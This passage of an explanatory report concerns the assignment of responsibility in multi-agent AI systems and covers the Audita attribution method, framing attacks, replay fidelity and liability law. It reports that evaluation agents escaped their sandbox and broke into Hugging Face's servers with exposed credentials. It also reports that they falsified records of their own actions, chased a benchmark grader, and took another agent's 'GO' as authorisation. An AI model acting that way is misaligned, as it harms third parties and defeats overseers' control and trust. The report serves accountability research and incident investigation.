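| Planner | 1 | Pass on invoice details unchanged | No | Involved, as a faithful relay |
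| Each checker | 1/2 | Compare the account number with the one on file | Yes | Culpable |
| Payer | 1 | Pay only what the planner instructs after two approvals | No | Involved, not culpable |

The payer has a higher degree than the checkers but did nothing wrong, and a method that returned only a name or a number couldn't show both facts.

Read literally, the definition of culpability does not require an agent's breach to have contributed to the outcome. If the planner relayed the wrong account number faithfully but left out the required purchase order number, it would count as culpable for the loss, although the omission made no difference. An investigator should therefore check that the breach itself contributed to the outcome.

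### How well it did

Du and Chen tested Audita on two kinds of failure. The first came from a group of language-model agents solving school maths problems, in which three solvers proposed answers, an aggregator combined them, and a verifier checked the result. The researchers inserted faults and verified every label by replay. The second came from CulpaBench, a benchmark of accidents in a simulated robot facility.

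They measured error by adding up the differences between each agent's reported and true responsibility, so lower is better.

| Method | Error on maths problems | Average error on CulpaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge that reads the whole log at once | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Audita | 0.159 | 0.000 |

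The version without access to the correct answers scored 0.159. A version with access scored slightly worse, at 0.170, because it blamed solvers that had fulfilled every duty but still got the answer wrong, and the benchmark counts such solvers as not at fault.

On the maths problems, Audita without its duties did no better than changing one step at a time, so the duties account for all of its improvement over that method. Shapley values did fairly well without duties, and the paper doesn't report a version that combines Shapley values with duties. With the smallest language model, Shapley values were more accurate than Audita (0.041 against 0.111, where lower is better).

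CulpaBench shows more clearly what evidence about effects adds. In one pair of accidents, the logged commands are identical, but in the second accident a lock stopped the second command from moving the machine. A judge that reads only the commands must give the same answer for both accidents, so it gets one wrong.

In another test, a worker was struck during maintenance because an agent never sent a required stop command. Audita identified only that agent as responsible in all 74 cases. When the prompt did not list that agent as a candidate, judges blamed an innocent agent in 67 to 100 per cent of runs.

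The researchers also made 300 accidents that no agent had caused. Audita attributed none of them to an agent, while the judges named an agent every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. That is a serious fault in a judge, but the comparison favors Audita because no message leads to the harm in these accidents, so its first check rules out every agent. The judges all ran on Qwen2.5-72B, an old model by late 2026, and a current one might answer "NONE" more often.

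Audita loses its advantage when nobody can rerun the system. Who&When contains only fixed logs, so Du and Chen tested a reduced version that reads the log without replay or signatures. It named the right agent in 40.8 per cent of cases, compared with 41.3 to 51.1 per cent for three ways of prompting the same model to act as a judge. It named the right step in 32.1 per cent, compared with 25.5 to 33.7 per cent. Du and Chen call these results comparable, which is fair for the step but slightly overstates the result for the agent, where the reduced version scored below all three alternatives.

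### Are the perfect scores circular?

Audita's error of exactly zero on CulpaBench is suspicious because the benchmark defines the true answer as the Chockler–Halpern degree, limited to agents that breached a duty, and Audita is designed to calculate the same thing. A judge that names one culprit can't get a redundant accident right on this scale, however well it reasons, because the correct answer assigns 1/2 to each of two agents.

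Du and Chen's defence is that the true answers come from a separate program that shares no code with Audita. That program removes commands from the simulated facility, reruns the physics, and checks whether the accident still happens. The comparison did catch a mistake in an earlier version of Audita, which dropped every stop command automatically and so missed accidents in which a badly timed stop had caused the harm.

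Du and Chen also based the benchmark on 42 public records of robot accidents. They concede, however, that none of these accidents had redundant causes, since wherever several things went wrong, all of them were necessary for the harm. The redundant cases come from legal and philosophical writing instead. As further support, they prove that in all their scenarios an event has a degree above zero exactly when it passes an established test of causation in legal theory, namely that the event was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome.

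The separate program is good evidence that Audita calculates its own definition correctly, but it can't show that the definition is right. Comparing Audita's findings with those of experienced accident investigators would help test that, but the paper reports no such comparison. Until somebody makes one, the method's ability to represent joint causes, omissions and accidents without a culprit seems a stronger argument for it than the zeros.

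### Framing an agent that followed the rules

An insider with a valid key can make an innocent agent an actual cause of harm. In the factory attack described earlier, the harm would not have happened without the innocent agent's message, so that agent passes the test for an actual cause, and a faithful replay confirms this.

Du and Chen also found a subtler version, in which the insider arranges events so that an otherwise inevitable accident depends on the innocent agent. Under the formal definition, the insider's conduct is then not a cause of the accident.

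In all 600 simulated incidents, the two attacks raised the innocent agent's degree of responsibility to 1, but Audita never found the agent culpable, because it had breached no duty. Audita's rules require a breach in the agent's own conduct for a finding of culpability, so the test mainly confirms that the software applies this rule. The rule also protects an innocent agent only if the agent's duties are sensible. A duty such as "Do nothing that contributes to an accident" would make every framed agent culpable, though software might not be able to check such a duty.

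Audita can also trace the framing back to the insider. It compares each agent's conduct with a reference policy declared beforehand, such as the behaviour of the vendor's own agent with a clean prompt. It then replaces the insider's deviations with the reference behaviour and checks whether the victim would still have been decisive. In 330 further tests, the attacker tried to shift the blame for the framing onto a harmless third agent. Audita identified the attacker every time and never found the third agent culpable.

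### Harmful errors that break no rule

Du and Chen prove that no standard based only on the record can catch every harmful error without also blaming some conduct that complies with the agents' duties. Suppose a checker compares an invoice with the supplier file, as its duty requires, but the file itself contains the wrong number. The checker approves the invoice, and the money is lost. The approval was a harmful error, so catching every such error means blaming the checker even though it did its duty.

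A second part of the proof shows that if such a standard did both, its findings would reveal from the record alone which answers were correct. Applying it would therefore be at least as hard as checking the answers to the original task. An auditor of Dana's payment can look outside the record and ask the supplier for the right number, but experts may still disagree about the right medical diagnosis or legal opinion years later.

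The verdict therefore depends heavily on who wrote the duties. When Du and Chen kept the causes the same and changed only the standard of duty, the finding of culpability flipped in 69.8 per cent of cases. The same thing can happen to Dana's checkers:

| Checkers' registered duty | Degree | Breach? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the amount with the purchase order | 1/2 | No | Involved, not culpable |
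| Compare the account number with the one on file | 1/2 | Yes | Culpable |

Du and Chen conclude that a verdict should always be reported with the standard used to reach it. The date of the standard matters just as much, because if Dana's company could rewrite its list of duties after the loss, it could choose which agents to blame. Anchoring a hash of the list beforehand, as is done with a log, would expose such a change.

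### Replaying an incident that won't repeat

Where a hosted model rules out exact replay, Du and Chen run the incident n times as it happened and n times without the suspected cause, and compare how often the outcome occurs. To limit the chance of a false report to α, Audita requires that

observed fall in risk ≥ required margin + 2 × √(ln(4/α) ÷ 2n)

The last term allows for luck. With α at 5 per cent, reducing it to 20 percentage points takes 220 runs of each version, and reducing it to 10 points takes 877. This might be affordable for one invoice, but if agents worked for hours during the incident, the runs could cost more than the dispute is worth.

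The replayed agents may also act differently from the original ones, so Audita reports what fraction of the replayed actions match the recorded ones. If the fraction is low, the experiment has tested a different sequence of events from the one being investigated.

Even software that looks identical may not replay faithfully, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp found in an experiment without a language model. They saved a simulated environment at 24 points and continued from each with a fixed procedure, while the simulation made tools fail at random. Although hashes of the saved states matched perfectly, the restored environment behaved differently from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when the failure rate was 5 per cent, and at 20 points when it was 20 per cent.

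The snapshots had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Five copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed, so comparing only the copies would have suggested that the replay worked. The researchers found the error only by comparing the copies with the original run. Once they saved the position as well, all 24 matched. The final result was the same in every case, so checking only the outcome would have missed the problem too.

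Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who uses replay to assign blame for an event should publish a measured rate of agreement between the replay and the original run. They found that none of the replay methods they reviewed, including *Causal Agent Replay*, was published with the kind of measurement needed to support its conclusions. For hosted models, they suggest showing that restored runs give the same range of results as the original system, within a margin fixed in advance.

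### The cost of searching for causes

Finding the smallest sets of causes means trying combinations of events, and each additional candidate roughly doubles the work. In Du and Chen's tests, Audita took 0.02 seconds for two candidates, 0.92 seconds for eight, 15 seconds for twelve and 62 seconds for fourteen.

If the doubling continued, 20 candidates would take a little over an hour, and the 41 companies' agents in the late-payment example would take more than 250 years. Dropping messages that had no effect shortens the list, and for a simple vote the formula above gives the degrees immediately. But when dozens of agents influence one another in different ways, an auditor would have to group them or accept an estimate, and Audita's exact results would no longer apply.

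## What the records showed when about 1,200 agents acted together

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing used a message board that the company had never approved. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The two companies and three outside researchers then tried to reconstruct what the agents had done, though there were far too many agents for an exact search for causes.

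### From a test to a break-in

OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of two models with a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to break into software through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. Some tasks were probably impossible. According to a technical report by OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

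From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. But they shared a service for installing software, and on 8 July one agent began using it as a message board, leaving messages for others to find. Agents also used flaws in the service to get onto the internet. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online and posted them on the message board. Over the next three days agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, collected more credentials and copied some private data. Hugging Face shut out the last of them on 13 July.

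Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) followed on 16 July. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events and could tell that an autonomous agent system had caused them, but it did not know which model the system used. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July while investigating an alert about its own systems. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and its own investigation had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. Hugging Face's logs showed what had happened to its servers, but identifying the operator required matching the two companies' records.

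### The evidence

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both nonprofits that study AI safety.

OpenAI gave them a copy of the board with about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. Once reassembled, the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI also provided about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote along the way. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long.

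The first 285 or so transcripts came from a search for signs of the break-in, which would tend to miss agents that used the board but never touched Hugging Face. After the researchers raised concerns about completeness, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had interacted with the main board, including some from the first set. To check the collection, the researchers picked 100 board messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in the collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. Because many transcripts had small gaps or broke off early, they captured a little over 90 per cent of that activity. The check resembles a financial auditor's test of completeness, except that both the messages and the transcripts came from the company under investigation.

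Hugging Face later published a timeline of about 17,600 actions. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes it at length. Hugging Face had matched logs from its own platform with logs it recovered from an outside computer that the agents used as a base. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to the timeline, so it is not a fully independent account.

| Record | Where it came from | What it helped to establish | Main weakness |
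|---|---|---|---|
| Board messages | A service run by OpenAI | How plans and tools spread | Agents chose their own names |
| Transcripts | OpenAI's evaluation system | Which agent did what, and the reasons it wrote down | Small gaps, and no times for individual actions |
| Logs on the outside computer | The agents' own activity there | The sequence of the attack | The agents controlled that computer |
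| Hugging Face's platform logs | The victim | What reached its systems | No view of the agents' reasoning |

Only Hugging Face's platform logs came from an outside party with its own record of the events, and the agents had gained extensive control over parts of its systems. OpenAI hosted the message board, but the agents had obtained administrator access by 13 July, a week before OpenAI made the copy. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to edit or delete messages, but found no successful attempt. They consider it unlikely that anyone altered the copy in a way that matters, though they cannot rule it out. Anchoring the board every hour would have largely settled whether anyone had altered it.

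Wijk and colleagues found that some agents also falsified records of their own actions, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts and always on a small scale. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two statements may refer to different copies of the record, so an auditor would need to know which copy each group examined.

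### Names that anyone could use

The board could not verify who wrote a message. Agents made up their own names, and any agent could post under any name. On 13 July one agent reported that it had accidentally posted as another and set off an action that nobody wanted.

Some agents responded by inventing a signature scheme, in which an agent published a public key next to its name and signed its later messages. By the end of that day at least 19 agents had published keys, and they had sent 429 signed messages. A valid signature showed that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name with that key, but not which agent that was. In one case an agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

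The service's login system was little help in identifying agents, because many had shared a credential before OpenAI rebuilt the service on 6 July, and the July board worked without a login. The researchers therefore had to match messages with the transcripts of the agents that wrote or read them.

They still misread one important name, "PHASEONE", for most of the investigation. They took it to be a phase of some joint project, and learned only on their third visit that it was usually the name of the board's main organiser.

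The totals of 1,200 agents on the board and 700 in the attack are probably reliable as rough counts. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90 per cent joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The counts stop at 13 July and rely mainly on one board. Agents also exchanged messages and files elsewhere, though the researchers believe this was a small part of the total.

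### How plans spread

The board's founder, PHASEONE10841, had concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the newcomer became the main organiser. It gave other agents hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and many recipients passed on parts of their work. Of 30 agents the researchers picked at random, nine had at some point received work that began with the main organiser. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 49 per cent.

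The attack on Hugging Face had different leaders. The founder had asked whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. An agent called 38148c found some in response, and on 11 July it discovered a way to make a Hugging Face server reveal private files. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. That afternoon an agent called JAN183411 became the first to run its own commands on the servers, and it later coordinated many of the others. The main organiser also assigned some tasks, but seems to have lost interest when the attack did not help with its own plan. An investigator who blamed the busiest agent on the board would have exaggerated its part in the attack.

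The transcripts also helped to separate influence from coincidence. On 9 July an agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, and about five hours later another agent did the same. The researchers believe the second agent came up with the idea independently, although the order suggests copying, because in its reasoning it described an overcrowded board and considered introducing "a new convention". A third agent wrote that it was adopting the convention after looking at somebody else's mailbox. This written reasoning partly served the same purpose as signed citations in Audita.

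### Why the agents attacked

Hugging Face inferred that "the agent" had wanted to steal the solutions to its test. The transcripts suggest that hundreds of agents were involved and that their motive was somewhat different.

Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a grader would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, and the attack could not have improved their scores.

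OpenAI's own accounts put more weight on stealing solutions. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in many cases agents kept attacking days after they had found the right flag, because of what they believed about the grader. That fits the researchers' explanation better. Server logs alone could hardly have shown that the agents were motivated by a false belief about the grader.

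A model's written reasoning is still only evidence of its motives, and AI agents did most of the reading because the researchers had far too much material to read themselves. The researchers gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages, made mistakes that the researchers missed for some time, and often accepted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The researchers noticed no lies but doubt that they would have caught them.

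When Hugging Face tried to analyse its logs with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It ran an open model on its own computers instead.

### Nobody had authorised the attack

The agents' instructions told them to use only the specified weakness in their assigned software. OpenAI says that no human directed the dangerous actions.

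Agents nevertheless gave one another orders, and some treated these as permission. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on, calling the message an authorisation. In a chain of signed grants, that message would have failed the first check even with a valid signature, because the agent that wrote it had no authority over Hugging Face's servers to pass on. The exposed credentials worked because they were genuine, but they did not prove authority either, since their owners had never allowed OpenAI's agents to use them.

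Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and declined to take part. The agents that joined may have been repeating behaviour they learned in training. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it believes they carried this behaviour over to the board.

People at OpenAI did authorise the test, and several of their decisions affected how far it went. A team noticed agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June on-call staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run using such a board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI paused some evaluations after an outage in early July and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. It used software to monitor models' reasoning in other settings, but not in these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would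 have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

These decisions are better evidence of who should answer for the attack than any message on the board. But the outside researchers had agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or its investigation process, so the public account of the decisions comes almost entirely from the company.

### Dividing responsibility among one company's agents

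It would be very hard to assign each of the 700 agents a degree of responsibility. Many repeated one another's methods, so removing any one agent would often have changed little. The agent that found the credentials may have made more of a difference, but the credentials were publicly exposed, and one of hundreds of other agents might have found them an hour later.

Only a rerun could test this, but the researchers could not use the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had withdrawn it. A list of duties would also do little to distinguish between the agents, since every agent that joined broke the same instruction.

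How an investigator divides responsibility among the agents hardly affects who must answer to Hugging Face, because OpenAI ran all of them. California later sued OpenAI over the incident. The division is more useful for preventing a repeat, because knowing that one model accounted for about 95 per cent of the attackers helps engineers decide which model to withdraw and which training to examine.

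Responsibility is harder to divide between organisations. The attack also exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems and in the software behind OpenAI's installation service, and used credentials that users had left exposed. If the agents on the board had belonged to twenty companies, an auditor would have needed to know who operated each one, and the names the agents made up for themselves would have been little help.

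### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI defined the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. The researchers questioned nine OpenAI staff and could request data, but they had no direct access to the company's systems. They could read the logs only in OpenAI's offices, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

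OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the researchers' report. It also limited them to thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so they paraphrased others. The researchers say that no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions, except in cases they mark in the text. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

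The investigators admit in a footnote that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in the future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and they deserve credit for disclosing the conflict. The conflict is still a good reason not to rely on investigations that need the company's goodwill.

The narrow scope seems a more serious problem than the redactions. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, told reporters that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and that the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which peaked on 19 July, may matter more. Readers can at least see where the report is redacted, but no independent researcher examined the later break-in under these terms.

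Limited access also left one event unexplained. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including those leading the attack. The researchers think an outside process shut them down, but they do not know what the process was or why it did so. The answer may be in system logs that they could not search themselves.

The researchers also had little time. OpenAI first invited them for two days and then asked them back twice. Cotra said they didn't understand the complex way the agents had organised themselves until the last day. A report written after the first visit would have been much less accurate.

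OpenAI replied that the collaboration set an important precedent and that the company would use what it learned to better support later investigations. The researchers praised the company's openness and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. But Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work at OpenAI, pointed out that outsiders inspect nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also have secrets to protect.

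### The case for independent investigations

METR had already called for a more regular process in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. It wants independent researchers to lead these investigations, or at least review them closely, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data to find out how the behaviour arose. In May, METR had published details of 44 earlier incidents at several companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

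The OpenAI investigation fell well short of this proposal because the researchers could not run the main model, and how its behaviour arose in training was outside their scope.

Companies can also choose whether to report such incidents. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wants to make reporting mandatory. With a legal requirement, investigators would not have to worry that a company might not invite them back after a critical report. But a company that cooperates only because it must may volunteer less, and the researchers got their best set of transcripts because OpenAI agreed to requests it could have refused. Giving investigators the right to demand specific records would address much of this concern.

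In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. They will mainly examine current models and safeguards rather than a past incident, but the same disputes about access have come up. Mother Jones objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI can approve research team members and choose which staff they speak to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. METR had argued in October that assessors should ideally have access comparable to an employee's to code and infrastructure. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one it had proposed.

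The terms for Apollo Research, another of the four, are more specific about publication. According to Apollo's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

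## From a named agent to a responsible person or company

Suppose an auditor proves that the supplier's agent put the wrong account number on Dana's invoice. Nobody can recover the 48,000 euros from the agent, because it owns nothing, cannot sign a settlement, and has no standing in court. A person or company has to answer for the agent's conduct, and there are usually several candidates: the operator that ran the agent, the user who gave it the task, the developer that built it, and the suppliers of its model and tools.

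In 2024 Air Canada suggested to a Canadian tribunal that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed. A California statute, AB 316, has barred a similar defence since 1 January 2026. A defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. But Srinivasan, a master's student in law, points out in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal that the statute gives a court little help in choosing between three companies whose agents caused a harm together.

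### The legal routes

A claimant can hold a person or company responsible on several legal grounds, each of which depends on different facts. The rules vary by country, so the table outlines only the usual ones.

| Route | What the claimant has to show | What to look for in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | The agent acted with authority that the company gave it, or appeared to give it | Grants and their limits, and what the company told the other side |
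| Vicarious liability | Someone working for the company did wrong in the course of that work | Who gave the agent its task, and whether the action was part of it |
| Negligence | Someone failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the loss | Warnings, skipped checks and earlier failures |
| Product liability | A defect in a product caused the harm | Versions of the model and software, and changes made after the sale |
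| Contract | A party broke its promise | The agreed terms, and the exact messages with their times |
| Joint liability | Several parties contributed to the same loss | What each company's agents sent, received and did |

Agency law binds one party to what another does on its behalf. A program isn't a person, so it can't be an agent in the legal sense, but a court can treat its messages as coming from the company that runs it. Signed grants show what the company allowed, but they may not decide the case, because authority that a company only appears to give can also bind it. If Dana's company had told its suppliers that the planner could agree to any price, a limit of 50,000 euros in an internal grant might not protect it.

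Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs its employees commit at work, even if the employer was careful. An agent is not an employee, so extending the rule to software requires an analogy. Srinivasan argues that the rule is also hard to apply because it requires a principal who authorised the agent's actions. If the planner had picked another company's agent to read the invoice, no person at Dana's company would have chosen that agent, and the company might not even know it took part.

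A negligence claim resembles Audita's test for culpability, which combines a breach with a cause. However, a court sets the standard of care itself and need not accept the duties that a company registered for its agents. It can also look beyond the agents to the people who set them up, such as whoever decided that the checkers didn't need to compare account numbers. Many legal systems restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, which would be an obstacle here.

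Product liability often requires no proof that the maker was careless, but US courts disagree about whether software is a product. Observer describes a case brought against Character Technologies after the suicide of a 14-year-old boy who had talked to its chatbot for months. The judge allowed product liability claims about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than about what the chatbot said. The parties settled in January 2026, so the ruling set no precedent.

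The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If a maker fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court must presume the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise. That gives makers a good reason to keep usable logs. But the directive compensates only individuals, and not for purely financial losses, so it would not help either company in Dana's case.

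The rules on component parts assume that a manufacturer selected the parts in advance, so they also fit poorly with agents that choose which other agents to work with. Srinivasan asks whether the developer of a coordinating agent becomes the "assembler" of a product when the agent brings in other companies' agents during a task.

Two businesses that disagree about who is responsible will usually start with their contract. A company may also have an indemnity from its software vendor, which is a promise to reimburse it if someone sues. Observer warns that an indemnity doesn't prevent the lawsuit and almost certainly has a cap. The injured customer never signed the indemnity and can still claim the full amount from the company.

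### The payment between two companies

Dana's company should first try to get the money back from whoever received it, through the banks or by suing the account holder. If the money is gone, the two companies have to settle who bears the loss, which depends heavily on the handoff between their agents.

| What the records show | Likely starting point |
|---|---|
| The supplier's signed invoice contained the wrong number, 4471 | Dana's company paid as instructed, so the supplier will struggle to demand a second payment |
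| The invoice contained the right number, 4417, and the planner changed it | Dana's company still owes 48,000 euros and may have a claim against the planner's developer |
| The companies' logs disagree and neither is reliable | The party with the burden of proof is likely to lose |

In the last case, that party may well be Dana's company, because a debtor who says it has paid usually has to prove it. A signed receipt for the invoice would then help the company prove payment far more than a detailed record of the three votes would.

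The supplier only needs to show that Dana's company failed to take reasonable care, which might reduce what the company can recover. It does not need to know which of the three checkers made a mistake, because the company operated all of them. In a legal system that divides losses by fault, the company would recover 36,000 euros if a court found the supplier 75 per cent at fault for the wrong number and the company 25 per cent at fault for not checking it. These percentages are a legal judgment about the parties' conduct, so a court could not simply copy them from degrees of responsibility or Shapley values, which measure causal influence.

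If an outside vendor had supplied one of the checkers, it would matter which one failed. Dana's company could then try to recover part of its loss from the vendor, but it would have to prove what the vendor had promised, what its checker received, and whether the other two approvals would have released the money anyway.

The contract could settle much of this in advance. It might require a phone call before new account details take effect, or make each company pay for errors in messages its own agents signed. The second clause would shorten the dispute, because the auditor would only have to establish whose key signed the wrong number.

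### Fault or strict liability

Lawyers and engineers who want detailed attribution usually assume that the party at fault should pay. Under strict liability, an agent's operator would pay for harm the agent caused even if the operator had been careful. The choice of rule determines how much an investigator has to prove.

The best argument for fault-based liability is that it puts the cost of harm on whoever could have prevented it at reasonable expense. If an operator tested its agent thoroughly, but a tool vendor shipped a faulty update and kept quiet about it, making the operator pay penalises the careful company. It may also discourage useful systems whose operators can't control every supplier. Supporters can add that better logs remove the traditional justification for strict liability, that nobody outside the company can find out what went wrong. On this view, identifying the agent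 and the breached duty can be enough to decide the case.

The best argument for strict liability is that the operator holds the evidence. An injured outsider usually can't inspect the agents, while the operator chose them, profits from them and controls their logs. Under a fault rule, an operator with poor records may escape liability because the victim can't prove a breach. Strict liability would make that operator pay the victim, and its poor records would then prevent it from proving its own claim against a supplier. The operator can also buy insurance and include the cost in its prices.

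Detailed attribution would still be useful under strict liability, but mainly after the victim has been compensated. Insurers would need it to set premiums, operators to recover money from suppliers, and engineers to repair the system.

Strict liability does not, however, remove the need for attribution between companies. Dana's case has two operators, and each could say that the other's agent caused the loss. Somebody still has to establish whether the number went wrong before or after the handoff. The rule saves the most work when one company ran all the agents, as OpenAI did in the attack on Hugging Face.

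As a compromise, a court could presume that the coordinating agent's developer is responsible unless the developer proves otherwise. Another compromise is to hold several companies jointly liable, so that the victim can collect the full amount from any of them and the companies then divide it among themselves. Strict or joint liability seems fairer to people who had no part in the arrangement, such as a patient harmed by a chain of medical agents. Two businesses that chose to connect their agents need that protection less, because they can agree on records and risks beforehand.

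### Many hands and responsibility gaps

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of "many hands": when many people and organisations contribute to a computer system, each can blame the others, and the harm may appear to be nobody's fault. One of the paper's examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programming errors, weak testing and poor responses to early reports all contributed. Nissenbaum also listed other obstacles to accountability, including treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting software owners disclaim liability.

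Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that a person is fairly responsible for a machine only if they can control it and predict, at least roughly, what it will do. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may follow rules that nobody wrote or can foresee. Matthias concluded that in some cases neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fairly be blamed.

Good records help much more with the problem of many hands than with Matthias's responsibility gap. If nobody can tell who changed the account number, a signed graph of messages may show who did. But if nobody could have predicted a system's decision, even a perfect log of it does not change that.

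A common reply to Matthias is that people can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular event. Dana's company may not have foreseen that its planner would swap two digits on a certain day, but anyone who automates payments can foresee that some will go to the wrong account. People also controlled the decision to run the agents without a check on account numbers. This reply is convincing for familiar kinds of mistakes but weaker when agents behave in a way that neither tests nor earlier incidents suggested.

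Another reply is to separate compensation from blame. A legislature can make an operator pay for unforeseeable harm without claiming the operator behaved badly, as legislatures already do for some dangerous activities. This would compensate the victim but not identify who did wrong. Nissenbaum drew the same distinction and recommended both clearer standards of care and strict liability for some software, partly because strict liability would push producers to take more care.

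Observer suggests a practical response to the problem of many hands: name a person who is accountable for each deployed system and has the authority to change it or shut it down. This establishes who is responsible within one company, but not when several companies are involved. The named person also needs real authority and enough staff, or the company will only have decided in advance whom to blame.

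### When blame falls on the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people close to an automated system can absorb the blame for failures they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Logs could make this worse, because they record who approved an action and when, but may not record a decision to understaff the approval team.

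Suppose Dana had clicked "approve" on the payment. The log would make the payment look like Dana's decision, even if Dana had 200 payments to approve that afternoon, saw only the amounts, and couldn't check the account numbers. In that case, the manager who designed the process would have had more control over the outcome. Similarly, the person who sets a drone swarm's combining rule may have more control than anyone who watches it fly.

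A fair record would therefore include what the approver saw, how long they had, what they could change, and whether they could stop the action. An investigator should also ask for records from outside the agent system, such as staffing plans, test reports, and the minutes of the meeting where the launch was approved.

For certain biometric identification systems, the EU's AI Act requires logs to identify the people who verified the results, but not to show how much time or information those people had. However, the Act also requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a company had an untrained employee approve a system's actions, that would be evidence against the company.

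### What the EU AI Act requires

The logging duties in the AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI that performs a safety function in certain regulated products. An agent that pays suppliers' invoices is probably not high-risk, so these duties might not apply to Dana's payment.

| Article | Who must act | Duty | Period |
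|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and markets it under its own name | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | The lifetime of the system |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control | As long as the system's purpose requires, and at least six months |
| 26(6) | The deployer, which uses the system under its own authority | Keep the automatic logs under its control | As long as the system's purpose requires, and at least six months |

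*Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires a system to be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, monitoring it after sale, and helping deployers monitor its operation. It sets a detailed minimum only for remote biometric identification, where logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

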